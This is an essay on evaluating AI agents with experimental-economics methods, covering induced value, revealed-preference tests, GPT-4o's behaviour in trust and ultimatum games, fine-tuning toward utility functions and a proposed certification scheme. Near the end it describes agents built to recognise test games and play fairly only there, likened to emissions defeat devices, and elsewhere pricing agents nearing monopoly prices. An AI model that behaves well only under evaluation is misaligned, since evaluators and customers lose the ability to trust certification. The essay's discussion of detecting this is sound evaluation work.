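# Evaluating AI agents' economic behavior with the methods of experimental economics

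## How economists control incentives in laboratory experiments

Experimental economics studies economic behavior through controlled experiments. Researchers bring people into a laboratory or onto a website, give them something to trade, divide or bid for, and pay them in cash according to their choices. Vernon Smith, who worked out many of the method's rules, shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. Researchers now run the same experiments on AI agents, programs built on language models that can shop, bargain and trade on someone's behalf. Researchers cannot pay these agents in the usual sense, so it is an open question how much of the method applies to them, and the answer depends on what purpose the cash payments served.

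Paying participants in cash helps economists tell whether a theory is wrong or they have misjudged what the participants want. Suppose an economist tests the theory that the price of a good settles where supply equals demand. She has twenty people trade coffee mugs, and the price settles higher than she predicted. The theory may be wrong, or it may be right and the traders may have valued the mugs more than she assumed. She can't separate these explanations using the trading record alone, because the theory's prediction depends on how much the traders valued the mugs, which she doesn't know.

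### Induced value

In a 1976 paper, Smith proposed that experimenters set participants' preferences rather than guess at them. The experimenter invents a commodity with no use and promises each buyer a stated sum of money for every unit the buyer acquires. Economists use the term induced value for the value an experimenter gives to an abstract object or action by promising a known reward for it. The reward medium is whatever the experimenter pays in, usually cash.

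Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the argument in a few lines. Let R(q) be the dollars that a buyer will receive from the experimenter for q units, with each further unit adding less than the one before. The buyer pays the market price p for every unit and goes home with R(q) − pq. How much satisfaction that money brings is the buyer's own affair. Call it U[R(q) − pq], where U is a function the experimenter has never seen. A buyer who is doing as well as possible has chosen q so that a small change in it would make no difference, which in calculus means

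U′[R(q) − pq] × [R′(q) − p] = 0.

The first factor is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. If the buyer always prefers more money to less, that factor is above zero, and dividing both sides by it leaves R′(q) = p. The buyer therefore buys until one more unit would redeem for exactly its price. Since U no longer appears in the equation, two people with the same redemption schedule have the same demand even if they feel differently about money. The experimenter set the schedule and so knows that demand.

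An experimenter might agree to pay a buyer 5 dollars for the first unit, 4 for the second and 3 for the third, in a market where the price is 3.50.

| Units bought | Redemption money | Cost at 3.50 each | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 10.50 | 1.50 |

Suppose a buyer's first, second and third units are worth 5, 4 and 3. At a price of 3.50, buying two units earns 2.00, while buying one or three earns 1.50, so anyone who prefers more money buys two. At 2.90, the third unit is also worth buying because it adds ten cents of profit. At 4.50, only the first unit is worth buying. The values 5, 4 and 3 are therefore this buyer's demand curve.

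The experimenter controls sellers' incentives in a similar way, by assigning a cost to each unit and paying the seller the price minus that cost. Adding up the buyers' values and the sellers' costs gives market supply and demand before anyone trades, and therefore the competitive equilibrium price, at which the quantity offered equals the quantity wanted. Cox and Sadiraj point out in their handbook chapter *Incentives* that this also makes a market's efficiency measurable. When a buyer with value V trades with a seller with cost C at price P, the buyer earns V − P and the seller earns P − C. Together they gain V − C, whatever the price. Efficiency is the sum of these gains over all trades, divided by the largest sum that the assigned values and costs allow.

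The subject's marginal utility of money, U′, also cancels in choices between two goods. If the experimenter pays a subject V(y, X) for holding y of a private good while the group settles on X of a public one, the subject will trade the private good for the public one at the rate (U′V<sub>X</sub>)/(U′V<sub>y</sub>), which equals V<sub>X</sub>/V<sub>y</sub>. When the payment is uncertain, however, the shape of U matters, so a cautious buyer and a bold one can choose differently from the same payment schedule. Experimenters who need to neutralize this sometimes pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, because under the standard theory a ticket's value rises linearly with the chance of winning.

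Smith answers the objection that this arrangement is contrived by pointing out that shares, bonds and paper money are also intangible, and that people value them for what they entitle the holder to claim. An investor with no claim on Chrysler's earnings or assets would have no reason to buy its stock.

Two markets in the same chapter show why this control is useful. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that when demand rises steadily, the actual price should always stay below the market-clearing price. Smith gave private cards showing values or costs to 27 Stanford undergraduates and, in a second session, to 47 schoolteachers at Purdue. Between trading periods he replaced the buyers' cards with new ones that raised total demand. For three periods nearly all the contracts were at or below the equilibrium price, as Arrow's argument implied. But the average price was significantly above equilibrium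 by the fifth period among the students and by the sixth among the teachers. Smith's explanation was that traders who had seen prices rise began to expect further increases. An economist observing an ordinary market could not have found this error in Arrow's argument, because working out the clearing price requires knowing the demand curve.

### The conditions behind the method

The derivation rests on the clause "if the buyer always prefers more money" and on several unstated assumptions. Smith spent the next six years spelling them out. His 1976 paper had one postulate and some qualifications. His 1980 chapter grouped the qualifications under "complexity" and added a claim about the world outside the laboratory. The version economists still teach is in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (Smith 1991), a reprint of a 1982 paper. It has five conditions, and Smith credits the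 economist Louis Wilde with three of them: saliency, dominance and privacy.

Nonsatiation means that a subject choosing freely between two options that differ only in how much of the reward medium they yield always chooses the one that yields more. If this fails, U′ may be zero, and the step that removed U from the algebra would then divide by zero.

Saliency is the condition that rewards depend on the subject's choices in a way the subject understands. Without it, money gives subjects no reason to prefer one action to another. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, gives an example: a rule that pays the winner of an auction a stated value is salient, but a fee for showing up is not, because subjects keep it whatever they do.

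Dominance requires that the rewards outweigh everything else the subject cares about in the task, such as effort or boredom. Smith writes the subject's utility as U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of earning it. The experimenter sets M and cannot see E, so there is always some indeterminacy in the value actually induced. If the third unit earns a buyer ten cents and costs fifteen cents' worth of bother, a sensible person leaves it alone, and the real demand curve is no longer the one the experimenter drew. The practical cures are to make rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task and to pay a small commission on each trade, five cents in the markets with rising demand. (How far bigger payments improve human performance is a contested matter.)

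Privacy means that subjects know only their own payoffs, which limits envy and fairness motives. Healy adds that subjects who can see each other's payoffs may also try to earn the most.

Parallelism is Smith's claim that results established in the laboratory also hold outside it under similar conditions. He modeled it on the astronomer Harlow Shapley's proposition that the same physical laws hold everywhere, and economists still argue over how good the analogy is.

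*Contingent Valuation as an Experimental Science* (Bergstrom and Stoll, 1988) summarizes the purpose of each of Smith's conditions. Nonsatiation and saliency are enough to set up an economic experiment. Adding dominance and privacy makes it a controlled experiment that can test a theory. Parallelism matters only for drawing conclusions about other markets. Smith offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so an experiment that breaks one of them can still be informative, but the experimenter no longer has a guarantee that subjects wanted what the design assumed.

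### Markets with and without cash

Smith's evidence that payment matters comes from double auctions, which most stock exchanges use. Any buyer may call out a bid or accept a seller's standing offer, any seller may call out an offer or accept a buyer's standing bid, and each acceptance makes a trade. According to Cox and Sadiraj, traders in laboratory double auctions capture close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade within a few repetitions.

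The 1976 paper reports a harder test. All the buyers had the same value, all the sellers had the same lower cost, and there were more units for sale than buyers could use. Competition should then push the price down to the sellers' cost, 3.10 dollars, and give buyers all the gains from trade. When Smith paid everyone in cash, prices converged toward 3.10. When he paid only some subjects, chosen at random, convergence was slower. When he let everyone see everyone else's payoffs, prices stayed higher, which Cox and Sadiraj attribute to feelings about other people's earnings. A market in which subjects only imagined their profits failed to reach equilibrium.

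A few sessions are limited evidence for a general rule, but earlier work by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel supports the information result. In 1963 they published experiments on pairs of firms sharing a market. When subjects could see each other's profits, some maximized their own profit, some tried to beat the rival, and some aimed for the best joint result. Fouraker and Siegel therefore used bonuses to induce particular motives, and this worked very well. A bonus for pairs whose joint profit passed a threshold produced the cooperative outcome, and a bonus for whichever firm earned more produced fierce competition. With private payoffs and no bonus, subjects behaved as the textbook model of two self-interested firms predicts.

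Smith accepted that unpaid subjects who are told to imagine a profit often give satisfactory results in simple tasks. But in a passage that Gneezy quotes in *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of the field's rules, he worried that such imagined values are likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". He also thought that people may soon have all the "point" profits they want.

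Smith's 1980 chapter considers subjects who attach some private value to make-believe profit, as people do in board games. If that value rises with the profit, it motivates them in the same direction as cash and does no harm. But Smith expected the results of role-playing to vary more with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. An imagined payoff can therefore motivate subjects in the right direction and still be too weak or too variable to give the experimenter control. Researchers who offer money to a language model are nearly always in this position, because they offer a stated payoff, a reward that they describe but never deliver.

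### Honesty, neutral wording and truthful answers

Saliency depends on subjects believing what the experimenter promises. A promise of 4 dollars for the second unit induces no value in a subject who suspects a trick, which is one reason experimental economists refuse to lie to their subjects. Siegel warned in 1964 that college students were so used to hoaxes that they might not believe an experimenter who promised to pay them. Smith later said his real reason was that deception is immoral. Gneezy thinks the strongest argument for the norm is that deception damages other people's experiments. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some subjects, told them so afterward and invited them back. Fewer of the deceived subjects returned, and many of those who did played differently. The norm forbids false statements but allows experimenters to leave out a fair amount of information,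 and the field's flagship journal will not consider a paper that breaks it.

Economists also keep their instructions neutral. Smith advised against giving the abstract commodity a name such as "wheat", because the name brings in values that the experimenter did not assign. Loaded words can also cause a demand effect, in which subjects change their behavior based on what they guess the experimenter wants to see. In an experiment by Varda Liberman and colleagues, people cooperated much more in a game called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game".

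Gneezy thinks economists have overused neutral wording. He cites an experiment in which Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave people a logic puzzle about checking whether a rule holds. About 20 percent solved it when the rule concerned abstract cards, and about 60 percent when it concerned the drinking age in a bar. Neutral wording can improve control but make a task harder to understand, and the saliency condition is not met if a subject doesn't understand the payoffs.

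When an experiment asks people what an item is worth to them, economists want an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one in which the truthful answer is the most profitable. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a subject states the most she would pay for an item, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is below her stated maximum, she buys the item at that price; otherwise she buys nothing. Because her stated maximum determines whether she buys but not what she pays, she cannot gain by stating anything other than her true value.

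A careless rule for paying subjects across a whole session can undo this control. Someone who faces ten gambles and will be paid for all ten may accept a risk she would refuse on its own, because winnings from the other nine could offset a loss. Cox and Sadiraj complain that payment rules in the literature often distort individual choices in this way, especially in experiments on risk.

### The standard games

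A handful of small games recur throughout experiments on people, and researchers have carried them over to AI agents:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps all of it.
- In the ultimatum game, the second player may reject the proposed split, and then both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero.
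- In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it on the way (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Every contribution makes the group richer and the contributor poorer.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

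These games don't fit Smith's conditions well. In the ultimatum game, people turn down real money. Cox and Sadiraj cite a survey of 37 studies in which the average offer was around 40 percent of the sum and responders rejected about 16 percent of offers. Keeping payoffs private would not solve the problem, because the theory being tested usually assumes that players know each other's payoffs. Market experiments use cash to override participants' own tastes, whereas dictator games use it to make generosity costly so that the experimenter can measure those tastes. A researcher who replaces the human participant with a machine therefore needs to say which of these purposes the payoffs are meant to serve.

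### The new subject

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that developers fit to text. It takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the model starts from, and in an experiment it contains the instructions, the rules of the game and the payoffs.

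Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word. The program raises every word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two words have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, they have about 94 and 6 percent at 0.5, and about 67 and 33 percent at 2. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word. The experimenter's choice of temperature therefore affects how much the model's answers to the same question vary.

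Developers build a model in two broad stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text, which makes it good at predicting how passages continue. They then turn this predictor into an assistant through post-training, which adjusts the model toward answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Much of what looks like a model's character, including its politeness and willingness to follow instructions, comes largely from this second stage.

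A scaffold is the software, tools, memory and standing instructions that turn a language model into an agent. It might let the model search a shop's catalogue, keep notes on earlier offers and place an order, with the model choosing each step based on the last. An experiment on an agent tests the model and scaffold together, and two agents that share a model can behave differently.

Economists use language models in two ways that are easy to confuse. In 2023 John Horton proposed one of these, treating the models as *homo silicus*, simulated people on whom researchers could try out an experiment cheaply before running it on humans. For this use, a model needs to behave like people. A model that always keeps the whole sum in the dictator game is a poor proxy, because many people give some of it away.

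The other use studies agents as subjects in their own right, because they will do some of the buying and bargaining themselves. Resemblance to people is then no longer the standard, since an agent that overpays for a flight costs its principal (the person or organization it acts for) the same amount whether or not a human traveler would have made the same mistake.

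## The case for treating AI agents as ordinary experimental subjects

The simplest way to study an agent in its own right is to have it play the standard games unchanged. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu, 2026) recommends that evaluators do this before anyone deploys an agent. The evaluator would observe the agent's choices, work out which preferences would explain them, and compare those preferences with people's.

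One argument for treating AI agents as ordinary experimental subjects is that most current tests miss behavior that matters in a market. A typical benchmark gives one model one request and scores the response, for instance on whether the model refused to help with a crime. A model can pass such a test and still overcharge customers when it sets prices against a rival. In an economic game, the researcher knows the payoff of every action and which outcome is best for the group, and can compare the results with decades of results from human players. The researcher can also change the payoffs and see whether the behavior changes.

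The larger claim is that an evaluator can use an estimated utility function to predict what a model will do when the stakes change, which isn't possible with a benchmark score of, say, 85 percent. The evaluator puts in the new payoffs and calculates which action has the highest utility.

### Consistent choices and utility functions

Economists developed revealed preference to study people, but they can also use it to study AI agents, which may not want anything. The method infers an agent's preferences from its choices by testing whether some utility function could have produced those choices. If one could, the agent behaves as though it were maximizing that function, and the economist doesn't have to claim anything about its inner wants.

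The test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. An agent that buys bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B has revealed that it likes A at least as much as B. If a choice or a chain of choices reveals this ranking, GARP requires that the agent never buy B at prices where A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

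Suppose an AI agent has 100 dollars a week to buy coffee and tea for an office. In week 1, coffee costs 10 dollars a bag and tea 20 dollars a box, and the agent buys two bags of coffee and four boxes of tea. In week 2, the prices swap, and it buys five bags of coffee and no tea.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 choice: 2 coffee, 4 tea | 100 | 80 |
| Week 2 choice: 5 coffee | 50 | 100 |

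In week 1 the agent could have bought the five bags of coffee and had 50 dollars left over, so it must prefer the mixed bundle. In week 2 it could have bought the mixed bundle and had 20 dollars left over, so it must prefer the coffee. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other, so these choices violate GARP.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious a violation is. The researcher counts a bundle as passed over only if it cost no more than some fraction e of the budget, and lowers e from 1 until the contradiction disappears. At 0.9 the limit is 90 dollars, so both passed-over bundles (at 50 and 80 dollars) still count. Just below 0.8 the 80-dollar bundle no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. Roughly, the agent behaved as if it had wasted a fifth of its budget. Consistent choices score 1, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026)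 points out that choices can also score 1 and still fail GARP when a passed-over bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

Researchers have run this test on language models since *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which covered budget decisions about risk, time, consumption and other people's payoffs. GPT's choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the test to answers on moral survey questions. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Passing can also mean very little when there are very many goods. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that even random choices then almost always satisfy GARP, because chance differences average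 out across the goods. Evaluators therefore need to choose budgets on which random choices would probably fail the test.

### GPT-4o in three games

GARP can show that some utility function fits the choices, but it doesn't identify which one. To find one, researchers pick a formula with a few adjustable weights and look for the weights that best match the choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Chen and Hansen, 2025) does this for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

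Lu and colleagues used three games. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Their versions of the trust and ultimatum games limit each move to two options, such as proposing an equal or an unequal split. Each game had six sets of payoffs, for a total of 18 scenarios. They ran 50 sessions of all 18 and started a new conversation for every scenario so that the model had no memory of earlier ones. They asked the model what it would do in each role and had it guess what other players would do. They told it that each point was worth a hypothetical 50 cents and asked it to choose whatever it thought would maximize its points.

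The human figures below come from 112 people who played the same games in a study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The last column shows results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 trained to reason step by step before answering.

| Choice (percent) | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 1 |
| Cooperate after the other player cooperates | 31 | 98 | 1 |
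| Cooperate after the other player defects | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Invest in the trust game | 44 | 97 | 0 |
| Return a share in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 0 |
| Propose an equal split | 51 | 96 | 2 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 |

GPT-4o also showed little payoff sensitivity, meaning its choices hardly changed when the relative payoffs of its options changed. In one prisoner's dilemma, a second player facing a cooperator could get 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating, and 15 percent of people cooperated. When defecting paid 80 points and cooperating paid 75, half of people cooperated. GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second, although its instructions were to maximize points. The one clear exception was the ultimatum game, where its acceptance rate fell from 96 to 54 percent when its share dropped from 20 points to 15.

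Lu and colleagues then fitted this formula:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × points behind − β × points ahead.

Here α is the weight on envy and β is the weight on guilt about being ahead. The third weight, κ, is for Kantian morality, named after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Another parameter allows for randomness.

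Suppose the second player can either defect, taking 90 points and leaving the other with 10, or cooperate, so that each gets 45. If we ignore κ for simplicity, defecting is worth 90 − 0.24 × 80 = 70.8 to a player with the average human guilt weight of 0.24, so that player defects. With a guilt weight of 0.61, defecting is worth 41.2, so the player cooperates. We can also predict that this second player would defect if cooperating gave each player 30 points instead of 45, which we couldn't predict from a benchmark score.

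Published estimates of GPT-4o's social preferences differ. Chen and colleagues report a guilt weight of 0.67, an envy weight of 0.18 (against 0.16 for people) and a Kantian weight indistinguishable from zero (against 0.10 for people). Lu and colleagues report 0.61 for guilt, 0.04 for envy and a small but statistically significant 0.05 for the Kantian weight. Both guilt weights are more than twice the human level. GPT-4o's choices fit the lower envy weight better. For a player with an envy weight of 0.18, accepting 20 points while the other player gets 80 is worth 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, less than the 10 points from rejecting, yet GPT-4o accepted that split 96 percent of the time.

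Chen and colleagues call off-the-shelf assistants "nice but naïve" and write that other frontier models behave similarly. The results for two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, are almost identical to each other and contradict the claim about other frontier models. Since o4-mini dates from April 2025, the agents now in use may not resemble either the assistants or these reasoning models.

They also describe the findings as robust to stakes and wording. Raising the stated value of a point to as much as $5,000 changed little. But when Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instructions that the human subjects had read, it cooperated 95 percent of the time with players who had just defected, up from 2 percent. The model appears very cooperative overall under both wordings, but the estimate of how it treats defectors depends on the wording.

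### Training an agent on a utility function

If an evaluator dislikes a model's preferences, the simplest way to try to change them is to instruct the model to act differently. When GPT-4o was told to act as a purely self-interested participant, its rate of cooperation when moving first fell from 97 to 66 percent. When moving second, it still cooperated every time the other player had, even though this lowered its own payoff.

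Lu and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one purely self-interested and one that weights self-interest and the Kantian term equally. Each version learned from 400 synthetic prisoner's dilemmas, in which a program had worked out the best choice for a player who expects others to cooperate as often as people do. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 81 and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. A self-interested player who moves first expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it should cooperate. When moving second, it should defect. The training text showed this arithmetic before the answer.

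The fine-tuning partly worked. The Kantian version's estimated κ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its guilt weight fell only to 0.44, and the target was zero. The self-interested version's guilt weight fell to 0.22, but its κ rose to 0.17 when it should have stayed at zero. This version always defected when moving second in the prisoner's dilemma, as intended. But it always cooperated when moving first, even when its own guesses about other players made defecting the better choice.

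To see whether the training carried over to a market, Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, and ran each condition three times. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging undercutting |
|---|---|---|
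| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as reaching and sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and the self-interested version as settling at it. Lu and colleagues report averages below the monopoly price for both. Still, the three types of agent charged different prices, and none of their training examples mentioned a market.

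The effects on safety tests are more surprising. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84, near the 0.88 of OpenAI's o1. Accuracy on the clear-cut questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 0.72 to 0.97. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests, and its factual accuracy stayed about the same. Lu and colleagues compared it with the original GPT-4o and other companies' models. Comparing it with a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 400 unrelated problems would help show whether the Kantian content caused these changes or whether any worked reasoning would have done the same.

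Results on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars were weaker. Chen and colleagues write that the Kantian version tracks human moral judgments more closely than the other two, but in Lu and colleagues' data, the original GPT-4o was closer to human judgments on more questions than the Kantian version was.

### The Federal Reserve staff study

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used a dictator game in which the second player may refuse the offer, but the first player then keeps everything. Most models offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. The amount at stake made almost no difference. When Cook and colleagues fitted a formula with weights for envy and guilt, most models came out more averse to inequality than people usually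 are.

The models' generosity depended heavily on how the researchers described the task. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested giving away about 1 percent when it advised the first player, but gave about 44 percent when it played that role itself in a scenario written in the third person. An agent spending its principal's money is partly an adviser and partly a player, so it isn't obvious which number applies. Cook and colleagues also rewrote the game, with the same payoffs, as a problem about a currency trader deciding what discount to offer. Offers moved toward zero, and the researchers think this was partly because the models no longer associated the problem with the academic literature on these games.

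Cook and colleagues then tried a task that unfolds over time. An unemployed worker collects a benefit and receives one wage offer each day, and any job the worker accepts is permanent. A consistent player accepts every wage above some cutoff and declines every wage below it. The cutoff shows how much the player values future income. Gemma 3 had a clear cutoff nearly every time, while the smallest model accepted almost anything. Where they could estimate patience at all, a dollar one period later was generally worth between 20 and 80 cents now, which implies much less patience than standard estimates for people. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and wording.

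### Good fit and good prediction

Cook and colleagues explain that the dictator game produced tidier results than the job search because the inequality formula is flexible enough to rationalize "essentially any observed behavior". Chen and colleagues accept this as the main objection to treating agents as ordinary subjects. A formula with a few weights can summarize any set of choices, so a good fit is weak evidence that the agent has the preferences the formula describes.

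GPT-4o's guilt weight is hard to interpret. In all twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, any guilt weight above 0.57 makes repaying the other player the better choice, so GPT-4o's record could come from either strong guilt or a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible. Lu and colleagues think the fixed rule may be the better description, and they warn against reading the weights as the model's true preferences. The game in which cooperation pays only 30 would help distinguish the two explanations, because a player with a guilt weight of 0.61 would defect and a rule-follower would cooperate.

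Chen and colleagues therefore require an estimated profile to predict behavior outside the games used to estimate it. They offer the pricing and safety results as evidence that this is possible. Those results show that training on one game can change behavior elsewhere, but the pricing results don't match the utility function's predictions.

Under the Kantian formula, a seller considers the profit it would earn if its rival charged the same price. This makes raising the price more attractive, because a matching increase by the rival keeps customers from leaving. Kantian sellers should therefore charge more than self-interested ones. With the experiment's demand function and κ at 0.5, the predicted single-round price is about 1.71, against 1.47 for self-interested sellers. But the Kantian agents charged less than the self-interested ones under both prompts, so an evaluator who relied on the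 formula would have predicted the effect in the wrong direction. The fine-tuning may have taught the model something broader, such as fairness to customers, which the formula has no term for.

### Certification before deployment

Chen and colleagues want to turn these methods into a certification system. An evaluator would choose games that suit the agent's work, such as a trust game for an agent that handles clients' money or a repeated pricing game for one that sets prices. Once the evaluator had estimated the agent's preferences, the developer could train it toward a chosen utility function. The evaluator would then test the trained agent on safety benchmarks and market simulations not used in training.

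A certificate would apply only to a specific model version with specified standing instructions, tools, domain and decision-making powers. If the developer changed the model, the scaffold or the domain, the agent would need retesting. GPT-4o's rate of cooperation with defectors rose from 2 to 95 percent when only its instructions changed, which is a good argument for being this strict.

Developers wouldn't have to publish their code or training data, because evaluators could test the agent through controlled access. In the lighter version of the scheme, a developer that disclosed how it trained the model and passed the tests would be presumed not negligent in court if the agent later caused harm, unless someone showed otherwise. In the stricter version, developers of high-impact systems would have to carry insurance, and insurers would have a reason to insist on certificates.

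A firm might try to cheat by adding software that recognizes the famous games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues reply that evaluators can keep drawing new payoffs, descriptions and settings from a range too large to prepare for. Uniformly fair play would also stand out, because it wouldn't respond to payoffs. They want the law to treat such software like the defeat devices that some carmakers used to pass emissions tests.

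These safeguards should catch crude cheating. They would be less effective against a firm that fine-tuned its agent to respond sensibly to payoffs only in games. Such fine-tuning may take little data, since Lu and colleagues needed only 400 examples to make GPT-4o's play more responsive. Detecting it would require realistic simulations of the agent's actual work, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the existing archive of games doesn't cover every high-stakes use.

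## The case that payoff-based experiments are ill-posed for language models

Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth a hypothetical 50 cents, but they didn't pay it and had no way to. The objection to such designs is that they are ill-posed, meaning their results can't settle the question they were designed to study. With cash, the economist in the mug market didn't have to guess what the traders wanted, but points may not remove that guesswork for a language model. GPT-4o usually took 45 points when it could have had 90. It may have given weight to the other player's earnings, or it may have given little weight to points at all. If the experimenter can't tell these explanations apart, a guilt weight fitted to the choices has no clear meaning.

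Smith's conditions must hold before an experimenter can assume that subjects are trying to earn the money, so they are a good guide to what is missing when the subject is a model.

### Payments that never arrive

Nonsatiation means always choosing more of the reward over less. A model seems to satisfy this easily, since it will very likely take 60 points over 40 when nothing else is at stake. But people have a reason to take more because, as Smith pointed out, the instructions give them a right to claim real money.

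A model can't use such a right. It buys nothing after the session, and in a new conversation it has no record of what it earned before. An experimenter could give the agent control of a real bank account, but the money would belong to whoever runs the agent, and the model wouldn't have to go without anything if the balance fell to zero.

The lack of a real payoff matters most in experiments on risk. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had four models play the bomb risk game. A player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns the same amount for each, but one box hides a bomb, and opening it wipes out the earnings. Opening k boxes earns k(100 − k)/100 times that amount on average, which is highest when k is 50. DeepSeek-V3 opened exactly 50, while GPT-4o was more cautious than people usually are. A cautious person gives up some expected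 earnings to lower the chance of earning nothing. GPT-4o receives nothing whichever boxes it opens, so it is hard to say what it gains by being cautious.

Saliency, the link between choices and rewards, is also in doubt. Models can usually follow a simple payoff table, but the payment exists only as a description. A model may have learned enough about itself in training to produce an answer that points this out. Wang and colleagues quote one such answer from an earlier experiment: "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment."

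Researchers usually discard such replies and rerun the question until they have enough usable answers. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments, and only four reported how many answers were unusable. Discarding badly formatted answers does little harm, but discarding the runs in which the model correctly stated that nobody could pay it leaves a sample of runs in which it answered as if it could be paid.

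Refusals seem to be rarer now. When Wang and colleagues gave four models a series of budget decisions, three never produced an unusable answer and the fourth did so in a single simulation. That could be because the models treat the promised payment as real or because developers have trained them to go along with hypothetical scenarios, and the answers look the same either way.

### Costs and competing habits

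Smith saw the effort of earning the reward as the main threat to dominance. A model has no such effort to weigh against the reward. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues ran 23 models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. The two most accurate models each completed 20 runs of a task for under 25 cents on average, which the account holder pays.

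What competes with the payoff table in a model is training. Developers train assistants to be fair and cautious, to refuse some requests and to please the user. Suppose a model chooses as if each point were worth w and cooperating carried a fixed bonus h. When defecting pays 90 and cooperating pays 45, it defects only if

45w > h.

An experimenter who suspects that a human subject has a bonus like this can multiply all the payoffs by ten or a hundred. The person wants money, so w is above zero and a large enough multiple will outweigh h. For a model, w may be zero, or it may shrink as the payoffs grow if the model responds to which number is larger but hardly at all to the size of the difference.

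Raising the stated value of a point to $5,000 changed GPT-4o's play very little. This is consistent with a w of zero but doesn't prove it. Under the formula with envy and guilt, multiplying the payoffs also multiplies the gap between the players, so choices would stay the same even if points mattered a great deal. Still, experimenters usually fix weak incentives by paying more, and raising the stated payoff here gives them no more control.

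Other results have the same ambiguity. In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o gave away half the money as dictator, and as responder in the ultimatum game it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. A person with strong guilt and no envy might play this way, but so might a system trained to be agreeable in every role.

### Copies and principals

An experimenter can formally satisfy the privacy condition by leaving the other player's payoffs out of the prompt. But privacy is supposed to make each subject decide independently, and it doesn't do so when both players are copies of one model. Copies that read similar instructions tend to reason alike, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

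Take the prisoner's dilemma from Lu and colleagues' training example, with 81 each for mutual cooperation, 38 each for mutual defection, and 90 against 34 when only one player defects. Let p be the chance that the copy makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as a guide to the copy's expects

- 81p + 34(1 − p) from cooperating, and
- 38p + 90(1 − p) from defecting.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff once p exceeds about 0.57. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's cooperation doesn't cause the other's. But an agent that reasoned this way would cooperate even if it cared only about its own points. Its choices could also look like Kantian morality, since the Kantian term in Lu and colleagues' formula is based on the other player making the same choice. Even copies that never reason about each other can make matching moves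 out of shared habit, which an observer could mistake for coordination.

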